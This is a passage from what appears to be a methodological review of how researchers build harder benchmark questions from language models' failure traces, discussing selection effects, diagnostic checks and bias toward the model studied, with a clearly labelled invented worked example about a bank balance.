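Without the error analysis, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on text items rose from 14.8% to 68.9%, and the share of items that followed their card fell from 93.6% to 48.0%. The fall is expected, because a writer without a diagnosis can match one only by chance. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the diagnosis helps make items hard. But more than half of the text items in the complete version depend on missing knowledge, so accuracy may have risen because the system without the analysis stopped withholding facts. On the table items, which all involve faulty reasoning, accuracy rose by only 11.4 points.

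Removing the reviewers made text and table items harder, but the annotators also found fewer of them answerable, so some were probably harder because they were broken. Removing the reasoning skeleton raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the reasoning items from 13.9% to 56.8% for text and from 55.0% to 66.5% for graphs, but lowered it from 50.3% to 34.1% for tables. The share of reasoning items that followed their card fell from 91.3% to 80.0%. The skeleton therefore seems to keep items close to the diagnosis, but it doesn't always make them harder.

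### Doubts about the scores and the diagnoses

Ten models took the finished test. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 48.2% according to the body of the paper and 46.4% according to its results table. The model's score on text items with missing knowledge differs much more, at 29.8% in one and 54.3% in the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the main obstacle, above all in text. But in the table, the ten models average 24.7% on those text items and 21.6% on text items that test reasoning. The conclusion does hold for graphs, where they average 17.8% on items with missing knowledge and 51.4% on items that test reasoning.

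The scoring may also have lowered the results for text, because an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, and some references are long. For example, one question is what kind of platform a retired official founded, and the reference answer is "a platform where independent captains could share hazard reports to improve corridor safety". A model that gave the same information in fewer words would get no credit.

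Chen and colleagues had only GPT-5.2's elicited traces to work from when diagnosing its errors. For text questions, they asked the analyser to reconstruct a "plausible" trace of two to four steps ending in GPT-5.2's wrong answer, with a sentence from the source as evidence for each step. The analyser had to do this even if nothing in the source supported the answer. It then based its error report mainly on the difference between the evidence in this reconstruction and the evidence for the correct answer, using GPT-5.2's own explanation only as additional support.

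The diagnosis explains how a model could have reached the wrong answer, but GPT-5.2 may have reached it differently. For graph questions, the analyser also had to choose from a predefined set of seven reasoning errors, such as reading a relation backwards or returning only part of a list. *PetriBench* deliberately gave its agent no predefined set.

GPT-5.2 also analysed its own failures and wrote the new items. If it misunderstood why it had failed, it would have built the misunderstanding into the questions. It scored only 34.3% on the finished test. A model that plans the answer before the question can write items that it can't solve later, but wrong reference answers would also lower its score.

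### A worked example

This example is invented, and both questions are far too easy for current models. In the seed question, a snail starts at the bottom of a 10-metre well, climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. On which day does it get out?

The model's trace starts from a net gain of 1 metre a day, which gives day 10 as the answer, and repeats this reasoning several times. Near the end, the model lists the snail's position day by day. The snail is at 7 metres after seven nights, so it reaches the top during day 8, which is the model's final answer and is correct. *StressEval* would never use this attempt, because it collects only wrong answers, but someone reading the trace would see that the model corrected its mistake only near the end.

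In the form of a card, the diagnosis is:

- Bottleneck step: finding the first moment at which the snail reaches the top.
- Trigger: the height rises and falls within each cycle, so the stopping condition is met mid-cycle, before the height at the end of a cycle gets that far.
- Trap: dividing the distance by the net gain per cycle, which is quick and gives a believable answer.

The writer moves this to a new subject. An account starts at 0 and gains 30 each morning. It loses 20 on each of the first four evenings and 25 on each later evening. It closes as soon as the balance reaches 100. On which day does it close?

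The snail puzzle is famous, and a model may know a formula for it: subtract one day's climb from the depth, divide by the net gain and add 1, which gives (10 − 3)/1 + 1 = 8. The new question uses two different evening losses so that the formula no longer applies directly and the model has to work out when the account closes.

To check the answer, the writer calculates every balance.

| Day | Morning balance | Evening balance |
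|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 70 | 45 |
| 6 | 75 | 50 |
| 7 | 80 | 55 |
| 8 | 85 | 60 |
| 9 | 90 | 65 |
| 10 | 95 | 70 |
| 11 | 100 | closed |

The account closes on day 11. A solver who falls into the trap of using the net rate finds a balance of 40 after four days and a gain of 5 a day after that. The remaining 60 takes another 12 days, so the solver answers day 16.

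It helps that other mistakes lead to other numbers. A solver who uses the net rate and also overlooks the larger loss will answer day 10, because 100/10 = 10. One who overlooks the larger loss but checks the morning balances will answer day 8. That solver has handled the bottleneck step correctly and failed for a reason that isn't on the card. Adding the second loss blocked the formula but also gave models another way to fail. If most wrong answers were 8, the item would test attention to the changed loss more than it tests the diagnosis.

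The wording could also be misread. The balance on day 11 is exactly 100, so a solver who takes "reaches" to mean "exceeds" would answer day 12. Lowering the limit to 98 makes day 11 the correct answer under both readings and leaves the three predicted wrong answers unchanged.

### Writing from answers, or from no attempt at all

Other groups write hard questions without looking at traces. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness. A user describes the ability to test, and the system finds suitable public data and turns it into questions. The researchers used it to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, involving text, images and sound.

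After a model has taken one of these tests, BenchHarness can use the model's answers to write a new version. An agent first checks the reference answers to the items the model got wrong and sets aside any that look doubtful. It compares the remaining errors with similar items the model got right. Then it describes what made the wrong option tempting, what separates it from the right one, and what kind of source material would allow the same confusion. The description is close to a difficulty card, but the agent sees only which option the model chose. Xiong and colleagues tell it to treat any explanation of an error as a hypothesis, because an answer "does not reveal private model reasoning".

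The agent also tests its own guidance by making up the easiest question that would satisfy it, which any item writer could do too. If that question avoids the difficulty, the agent tightens the guidance or drops it. In the account example, suppose the guidance requires only an amount that rises and falls in every cycle. A question about the balance on the evening of day 6 would satisfy this, but the net rate alone gives the correct answer, 50. The guidance must also require a limit that the amount first reaches in the middle of a cycle.

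Xiong and colleagues compared one round of refinement with none on three benchmarks. With refinement, the share of candidate items that passed the final review rose from 62.5% to 72.0%, from 79.5% to 87.0% and from 61.0% to 71.0%. The reviewer, a language model, can reject items as trivial or wrong. But a higher pass rate doesn't show that models fail the refined items more often, or that they fail for the reason given in the guidance.

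The researchers compared model scores on six of the new benchmarks with scores on the original tasks for the same data. Models scored 80 to 100% on the original tasks and 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the new items. This difference measures the effect of the whole redesign, of which refinement was only one part. On the seven image benchmarks, Qwen3.8-27B, whose answers guided the refinement, scored 57.5 to 68.0%. GPT-6.1-Sol, which wrote the items, scored 91.5 to 98.5%, so these questions aren't hard for every model.

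CMT-Benchmark also relied on models' answers. The physicists writing its questions could see how models answered a draft and revise it in response. An expert can often guess from a wrong answer what the solver overlooked, for instance when a formula ignores a symmetry of the system. But an expert who revises a question until models stop giving the reference answer may end up with a question whose reference answer is wrong. The later audit found faults in most of the questions, though it doesn't show that revising them this way caused the faults.

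*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) creates a new question from an existing mathematics problem and its solution, without using a model's answers or traces. One agent works out which idea in the solution is hardest to find and predicts how an experienced competitor would begin. It then changes the problem to hide that idea, and can run code to look for patterns or counterexamples. A second agent checks the new solution for logical gaps.

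A third agent scores the new problem from 1 to 5 by how much harder the key idea has become to find. A problem needs at least 3 to pass, and one that only takes more calculation gets 2. Raising the limit on the account from 100 to 1,000 would therefore not pass, because the solver would only have to follow the balance for more days.

Guo and colleagues had five models each rewrite 100 problems and tested six solvers on the results. The solver did worse on the new problems in 28 of the 30 pairings of rewriting model and solver. GPT-5.2-High solved 70% of the originals, 70% of one model's rewritten problems, and between 61% and 67% of those from each of the other four. DeepSeek-Reasoner fell from 48% on the originals to 8% on the problems Gemini 3 Pro had rewritten. The rates on new problems cover only those that GPT-5.2-High, acting as an outside judge, had accepted as solvable. It rejected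 45 of the 477 that had passed the system's own checks.

So a writer can make problems harder without studying any model's failures, but then has no evidence about where models get stuck. The agent's prediction is about an experienced human competitor, whereas a model may find the hidden idea quickly and then fail in a routine calculation.

### Starting from a marked step in a raw trace

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote questions directly from raw traces. They gave news articles and questions about them to two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared every sentence of each trace with the article. The article supported every claim in only 6% of the DeepSeek model's traces and 28% of Qwen3-1.7B's.

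The researchers then picked cases in which the trace contained an unsupported claim but the answer was correct. As with the snail, a search for wrong answers would have missed these cases. The aim was to find a new question on which the same claim would lead to a wrong answer.

Nie and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the article, the original question and the trace with the wrong step marked, and had it write five new questions about the same article. Each question had to have an answer in the article, reuse the cue that had misled the model, and add at least one more distractor. They wanted the questions to make a model "commit early to an incorrect reasoning path and never recover", which amounts to causing fixation. Because the questions are all about the same article, they don't test whether the cause of the error carries over to another subject.

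Each model attempted every new question five times, and the researchers kept the one question in each set of five that produced the most errors. On these questions, the DeepSeek model failed 59.5% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 48.8%. If these rates come from the same attempts that the researchers used to choose the questions, selection could explain nearly all of the DeepSeek result. The DeepSeek model's answers to ordinary questions about the articles lack support 32.6% of the time. If the new questions were no harder and every attempt were independent, the model would still fail about 57% of its attempts at the worst question of five.

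Choosing the worst of five can't so easily explain the other result. Qwen3-1.7B gives unsupported answers to only 8% of ordinary questions, and the same calculation predicts about 23% for the worst of five, less than half of what Nie and colleagues found. The new questions were evidently harder for this model, but the marked step may not be the reason, because GPT-5.2 was also told to add distractors and make the wrong path look simpler. An evaluator could find out by giving GPT-5.2 the same articles and instructions without the traces, choosing the worst of five in the same way, and comparing the failure rates.

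## Whether the new questions are harder for the right reason

The sixth premise is that the diagnosed cause makes a new item harder, and does so for more than one model. A low pass rate doesn't establish this, because a model can fail an item for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

### Five explanations for a failure

The account item from the previous section illustrates the main explanations. The balance rises each morning and falls each evening, and the evening drop is larger from day 5 on. The account closes as soon as the balance reaches 100. The correct answer is day 11, but using the net daily gain gives day 16.

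| Explanation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | The model can't reliably carry out a step, even when warned about it | It checks every morning's balance but loses track when the evening loss changes |
| Trickier | The model can carry out every step, but the item tempts it into a wrong shortcut | It answers day 16, but answers day 11 when told to check the mornings |
| Longer | The item requires the same steps more times | The limit is 1,000 instead of 100, so the account closes on day 191 |
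| Ambiguous | The wording allows more than one answer | The question asks how many days the account stays open, and both 10 and 11 are defensible |
| Merely unlucky | The model usually solves the item | It answers day 11 in eight attempts out of ten, and the evaluator saw one of the other two |

A lower pass rate can also have more than one cause. Raising the limit to 1,000 makes the item longer but leaves the shortcut in place, and the shortcut now gives day 196. If the pass rate drops, the evaluator has to look at the wrong answers to tell whether the added length or the shortcut is responsible.

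### How little a single failure shows

Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 items with probability 0.8. In one run it fails about 200 of them. If the evaluator runs those 200 again, the model solves about 160, again 80%. The 200 items are no harder than the rest, but an evaluator who diagnosed each failure would have 200 explanations for failures that happened by chance.

Real collections contain both items the model usually solves and items it usually fails. Suppose the model solves each of 900 items with probability 0.8 and each of another 100 with probability 0.1. The table shows how many of each kind an evaluator would keep on average under three rules.

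| Rule for keeping an item | Ordinary items kept | Hard items kept |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails a single attempt | 180 | 90 |
| The model fails at least four of five attempts | 6 | 92 |
| The model fails all five attempts | fewer than 1 | 59 |

If the evaluator keeps items that the model failed on a single attempt, two thirds of them are ordinary, whereas requiring five failures out of five leaves nearly all hard items. The evaluator still needs fresh attempts to measure how hard these items are, because the model's pass rate on them is 0% in the five attempts used to select them, but its true pass rate is 10%.

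The measured gain from targeted training can depend heavily on how many times a model attempts each test problem. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems aimed at its weaknesses and compared it with one trained for equally long on the original problems. On AIME 2024, their model scored 16.7 percentage points higher with one attempt per problem, but only 3.8 points higher when averaged over 32 attempts.

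Luck can also make a model look more capable than it is. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, ran each model five times on 70 research-level physics challenges. They reported both average accuracy and the share of challenges each model solved consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.0%, or about 7 correct answers in 350 attempts, but solved no challenge consistently. An evaluator who ran the model only once on each challenge might have concluded that it could solve one or two.

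*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case (one question that a model gets wrong) from a failure mode (a recurring pattern of failures with a shared cause). Its system has a language model write questions with checkable answers, and uses the results so far to choose between moving to a new topic and varying an earlier question. It then groups similar failures and has a model describe what each group has in common. The system also shows this model failures at the edge of the group alongside the most similar questions that the tested model got right, to find where the pattern stops.

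This is a better basis for a new item than an isolated failure, but the system asks each question only once. Huang and colleagues assume that failures come from systematic gaps, so that questions close to a failed one are also likely to fail. If each variation fails with probability at least p, the chance of at least one more failure among n variations is at least

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

They treat one more failure among ten variations as confirming the failure mode. But a model that fails every kind of question 20% of the time would fail at least one of the ten 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. To show that a pattern exists, the evaluator has to find that the model fails the variations more often than it fails other questions.

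The comparison with nearby successes has the same weakness. If a model solves each of two similar questions 80% of the time and attempts each once, it will get exactly one right 32% of the time. A describing model could then explain a difference that doesn't exist. Running each question ten times would expose most such pairs.

### Items built against one model

Choosing items because a particular model fails them biases the test against that model, and repeated attempts don't remove the bias. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 items every time and fail the other 200 every time, and that their failures are unrelated. A test made of A's failures gives A 0% and B about 80%, although the two models are equally good on the full collection. A test made of B's failures reverses the scores. Real models share many failures, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still puts the model whose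 traces the writer read at a disadvantage.

Researchers argued about this before reasoning models existed. Around 2020, several groups made language tests harder by having people write questions until a model failed, or by removing questions that were easy for a model. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that such tests guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities they are supposed to measure. Phang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered test data with 18 different models. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models could change with the choice of filter. The filtered tests also contained disproportionately many questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the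 added difficulty probably came from ambiguity.

CritPt has a rule against this kind of tailoring. Physicists and AI researchers together read models' responses to draft problems to find and fix unclear wording, formatting trouble and loopholes, but they avoid selecting problems because of how one model behaves on them. Models' behavior still had some influence, since the contributors experimented with leading models throughout and say that what they saw changed the benchmark's design. The process also takes more than 40 hours of expert work per challenge.

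An easier safeguard is to test the finished items on models that weren't used to write them. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with tests written by AI agents. The agents had up to 16 hours to write about 50 cheap questions that would rank models in the same order as an expensive test of coding or command-line work. They weren't trying to make the questions harder. Each agent could see the results of seven models and query them, while the researchers kept three others back. The researchers then collected new responses from all ten models and checked how many pairs of models each new test put in the right order.

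The worst case was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. It ordered 70% of the pairs of visible models correctly, but only 13.6% of the pairs that included a held-out model (3 of 22, where chance would give about 11). Five of the ten tests the agents built did worse on pairs with a held-out model, and the other five did better. A test writer therefore can't use how well a test orders visible models to predict how well it will order new ones.

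Collecting new responses mattered even for the visible models. While building its substitute for the same benchmark, GLM-5.2 tried several ways of weighting the scores and reached 75% on the visible pairs. With fresh responses, its submitted test got 55% of them right. The submitted version may have differed from the one that reached 75%, but the selection arithmetic also predicts a drop like this when someone keeps the version that did best on one set of answers.

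### A designed trap that didn't attract wrong answers

If a question contains a trap, a model that falls into it should give the trap's answer. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a benchmark of 800 multiple-choice visual puzzles. The wrong options correspond to specific mistakes, such as confusing a mirror image with a rotation, so a model's wrong choice should show how it went wrong.

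They checked this on two kinds of puzzle. In Mental Transformation, the solver must recognise a rotated figure made of blocks, and in Paper Folding, work out where the holes are when a punched sheet is unfolded. One of the three wrong options in each puzzle is a designated distractor that closely resembles the correct answer. If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would pick the distractor in a third of their wrong answers.

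A chi-squared test measures how far the counts depart from that expectation. For each category, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. Suppose there are 150 wrong answers, with 50 expected on the distractor and 100 on the other options by chance. If 65 fall on the distractor, the statistic is 15²/50 + 15²/100 = 6.75, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If 55 do, the statistic is 0.75, which could easily occur by chance.

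| Puzzle | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mental Transformation | 0.59 (p = 0.44) | 3.21 (p = 0.073) |
| Paper Folding | 0.42 (p = 0.52) | 6.12 (p = 0.014) |

The models' wrong answers did not significantly favor the distractor on either puzzle. People's wrong answers did favor it on Paper Folding, so that distractor evidently worked on people. Sinha and colleagues also tested each item separately and found no reliable effect for any of them after correcting for the number of tests.

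The similar-looking distractors may still have had an effect. A further analysis that accounted for several responses to the same item estimated that the odds of choosing the distractor on Mental Transformation were 1.17 times what chance predicts. Given the large standard error, the distractor's true share of wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 50%. Combining the models may also have hidden differences between them. InternVL3.5 chose the distractor in about 45% of its wrong answers on Mental Transformation and 41% on Paper Folding, compared with 27% and 24% for LLaVA.

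The models may also have been too weak for the traps to matter, since a solver has to get some way into a problem before a plausible mistake can tempt it. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and GPT-4o scored 32.7% on Mental Transformation and 29.0% on Paper Folding, while people scored about 80% on both. The models' accuracy also stayed roughly flat from easy to hard puzzles, while people's fell steeply. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models lack the basic operations, but guessing would produce the same pattern. These are older models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it shows that a test writer can't assume a wrong answer came from the designed trap, and can't show that one item is harder than another if the model is guessing at both.

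### What a successful check looks like

If the new questions are harder for the right reason, the trap answer should be unusually common among the wrong answers, removing the trigger should restore accuracy, and new traces should fail at the predicted step. The writer should record these predictions before running any model, because almost any set of wrong answers can be explained afterwards.

For the account item, the trigger is that the balance reaches the limit in the middle of a cycle. The writer can remove it by changing one phrase, so that the bank checks the balance only in the evening and closes the account if the balance is at least 100. The numbers stay the same, but the correct answer becomes day 16, which a solver can now reach using the net gain per day. The results below are invented.

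| Version | Correct answer | Correct, out of 100 attempts | Trap answer, day 16 | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes as soon as the balance reaches 100 | Day 11 | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| Checks the balance only in the evening | Day 16 | 93 | (correct here) | 7 |

These results would support the diagnosis, because the trap accounts for 40 of the 55 wrong answers and accuracy rises to 93% without the trigger phrase. Length can't explain the difference, because a solver who lists every balance must list five more days in the version that models find easier. If the 55 wrong answers had been scattered, the phrase would still have lowered accuracy, but not through the predicted shortcut.

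The writer then needs a reader who doesn't know the diagnosis to mark the first unrepaired error in each of the 40 traces that give day 16 as the answer. If that error is usually in the line that applies the net gain, the model failed where the writer predicted. Two readers would be better than one, because readers often disagree about where an error is.

A third version can help distinguish a tricky question from a hard one. It keeps the original rule but adds an instruction to check the balance each morning. If accuracy recovers, the model could carry out the steps and had only been misled. If it doesn't, the model probably has trouble with the calculation as well.

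Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, use a measure that works in much the same way. They train one model in two roles. In one role it writes a misleading hint for a mathematics problem, and in the other it attempts the problem several times with the hint and several times without. The hint's score is the difference between the two success rates:

score = success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

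If the model solves a problem 90% of the time alone and 40% of the time with the hint, the hint scores 0.5, which is the drop in the solve rate. If the model solves the problem only 10% of the time alone, no hint can score more than 0.1. This limit is appropriate because failing a problem that was already too hard is weak evidence that the hint had any effect. Someone writing test questions can apply the same reasoning by building traps into problems that the model otherwise solves reliably.

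Hints written by the 4-billion-parameter version also lowered the accuracy of GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points. This is some evidence that hints designed to make one model fail can also work on others, although the effect is modest. An evaluator using this measure would again need to compare the results with those from harmless hints of the same length.

Another way to test whether the predicted step is what makes an item hard is to give the model that step's result. CritPt divides each challenge into two to four smaller questions, which models answer in order. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, averaged 15.3% when it carried forward its own earlier answers and 20.0% when it received the expert's correct answers instead. Earlier mistakes therefore explained some of its failures, but it still failed most of the questions when it had the correct answers to the preceding ones.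 If a model still failed most of the time after a writer supplied the result of the diagnosed step, the diagnosis would be missing most of what made the item hard.

All of these checks need repeating on models whose traces the writer never read. If only the original model favours day 16, the diagnosis describes a habit of that model. Nobody has yet run the full set of checks on items written from traces, although *StressEval* came closest by comparing items written with and without the error analysis.

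### How long the items stay hard

Researchers can use a diagnosis of a model's weaknesses to write training problems as well as test questions. Liang and colleagues first trained a model on a set of mathematics problems and tracked its accuracy on each one. They counted a problem as a weakness if accuracy stayed below 50% in every pass through the data and tended to fall over time. Another model then extracted the mathematical concepts behind these problems, recombined them and wrote new problems. A model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so the researchers discarded those that were too easy or too hard, for example by keeping only problems the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. This left 40,000 new problems for each model they trained.

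Average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was 10.0 percentage points higher for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 7.7 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter one, than with further training on the original problems. The smaller model's advantage is about 8.3 points if its two AIME scores are averaged over 32 attempts instead of one. In their weak areas, the models also solved up to 20.0% more of the problems they had consistently failed before. These diagnoses improved the models even though they name a topic and not a step, which makes them much broader than a difficulty card.

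Traps can also be used as training material. In *Seirênes*, the model learns by solving problems despite misleading hints it wrote itself, and the hints change as it gets better at resisting them. Average scores on seven mathematics tests rose by 7.2 to 10.2 points, depending on model size. The tests contained no such hints, so the training evidently did more than teach the model to ignore them.

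A model may not need many training examples to improve on the kinds of questions it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues trained two models on mixtures of questions the models had failed and questions they had answered correctly. Performance on error-prone questions improved with up to 150 to 200 training examples, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. Some of that improvement could again be the selection effect, because most of the error-prone questions were ones the untrained model had got wrong, and it would have solved some of them on a second attempt anyway.

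Newer models also tend to have fewer weaknesses of the kind *PROBELLM* looks for. It found 16 groups of failures in GPT-3.5-turbo and 5 in GPT-5.2, whose failures were in narrower subjects, such as a specialised area of spectroscopy. But the count depends on which model writes the questions, and GPT-5.2 had 10 groups when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. Whole benchmarks can also become outdated quickly. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose within a few months, although it isn't known whether training on diagnosed weaknesses contributed.

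Keeping the items secret offers only partial protection. CritPt publishes the solution to just one of its 71 challenges, which makes it difficult to train on the answers. But a developer needs only a published diagnosis of the model's weakness to generate thousands of similar problems, and may reach the same diagnosis independently by reading the model's traces.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the items are for. Someone who wants to compare models over several years needs items that stay hard, and a weakness that developers can remove in one round of training is a poor basis for them. But someone who wants better models can welcome an item becoming easy if it helped developers fix the weakness it exposed. Liang and colleagues treat failed problems as directions for improvement, and Huang and colleagues also present their failure modes as a guide to repairing models. On this view,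 an item that becomes easy within months because someone worked out why models fail it is more useful than one that stays hard for years because nobody has.

That argument assumes that training removed the weakness and didn't just teach the model to recognise a type of question. To check this, a writer can hold back a second set of items with the same trigger but a different subject, such as a reservoir that fills by day and drains by night. Suppose a new model solves the published account item 95% of the time. If it still fails half the reservoir items by using the net gain per day, it has learned to handle account questions but still has the weakness. If it solves those too, the weakness has probably gone, and the writer needs a new diagnosis.
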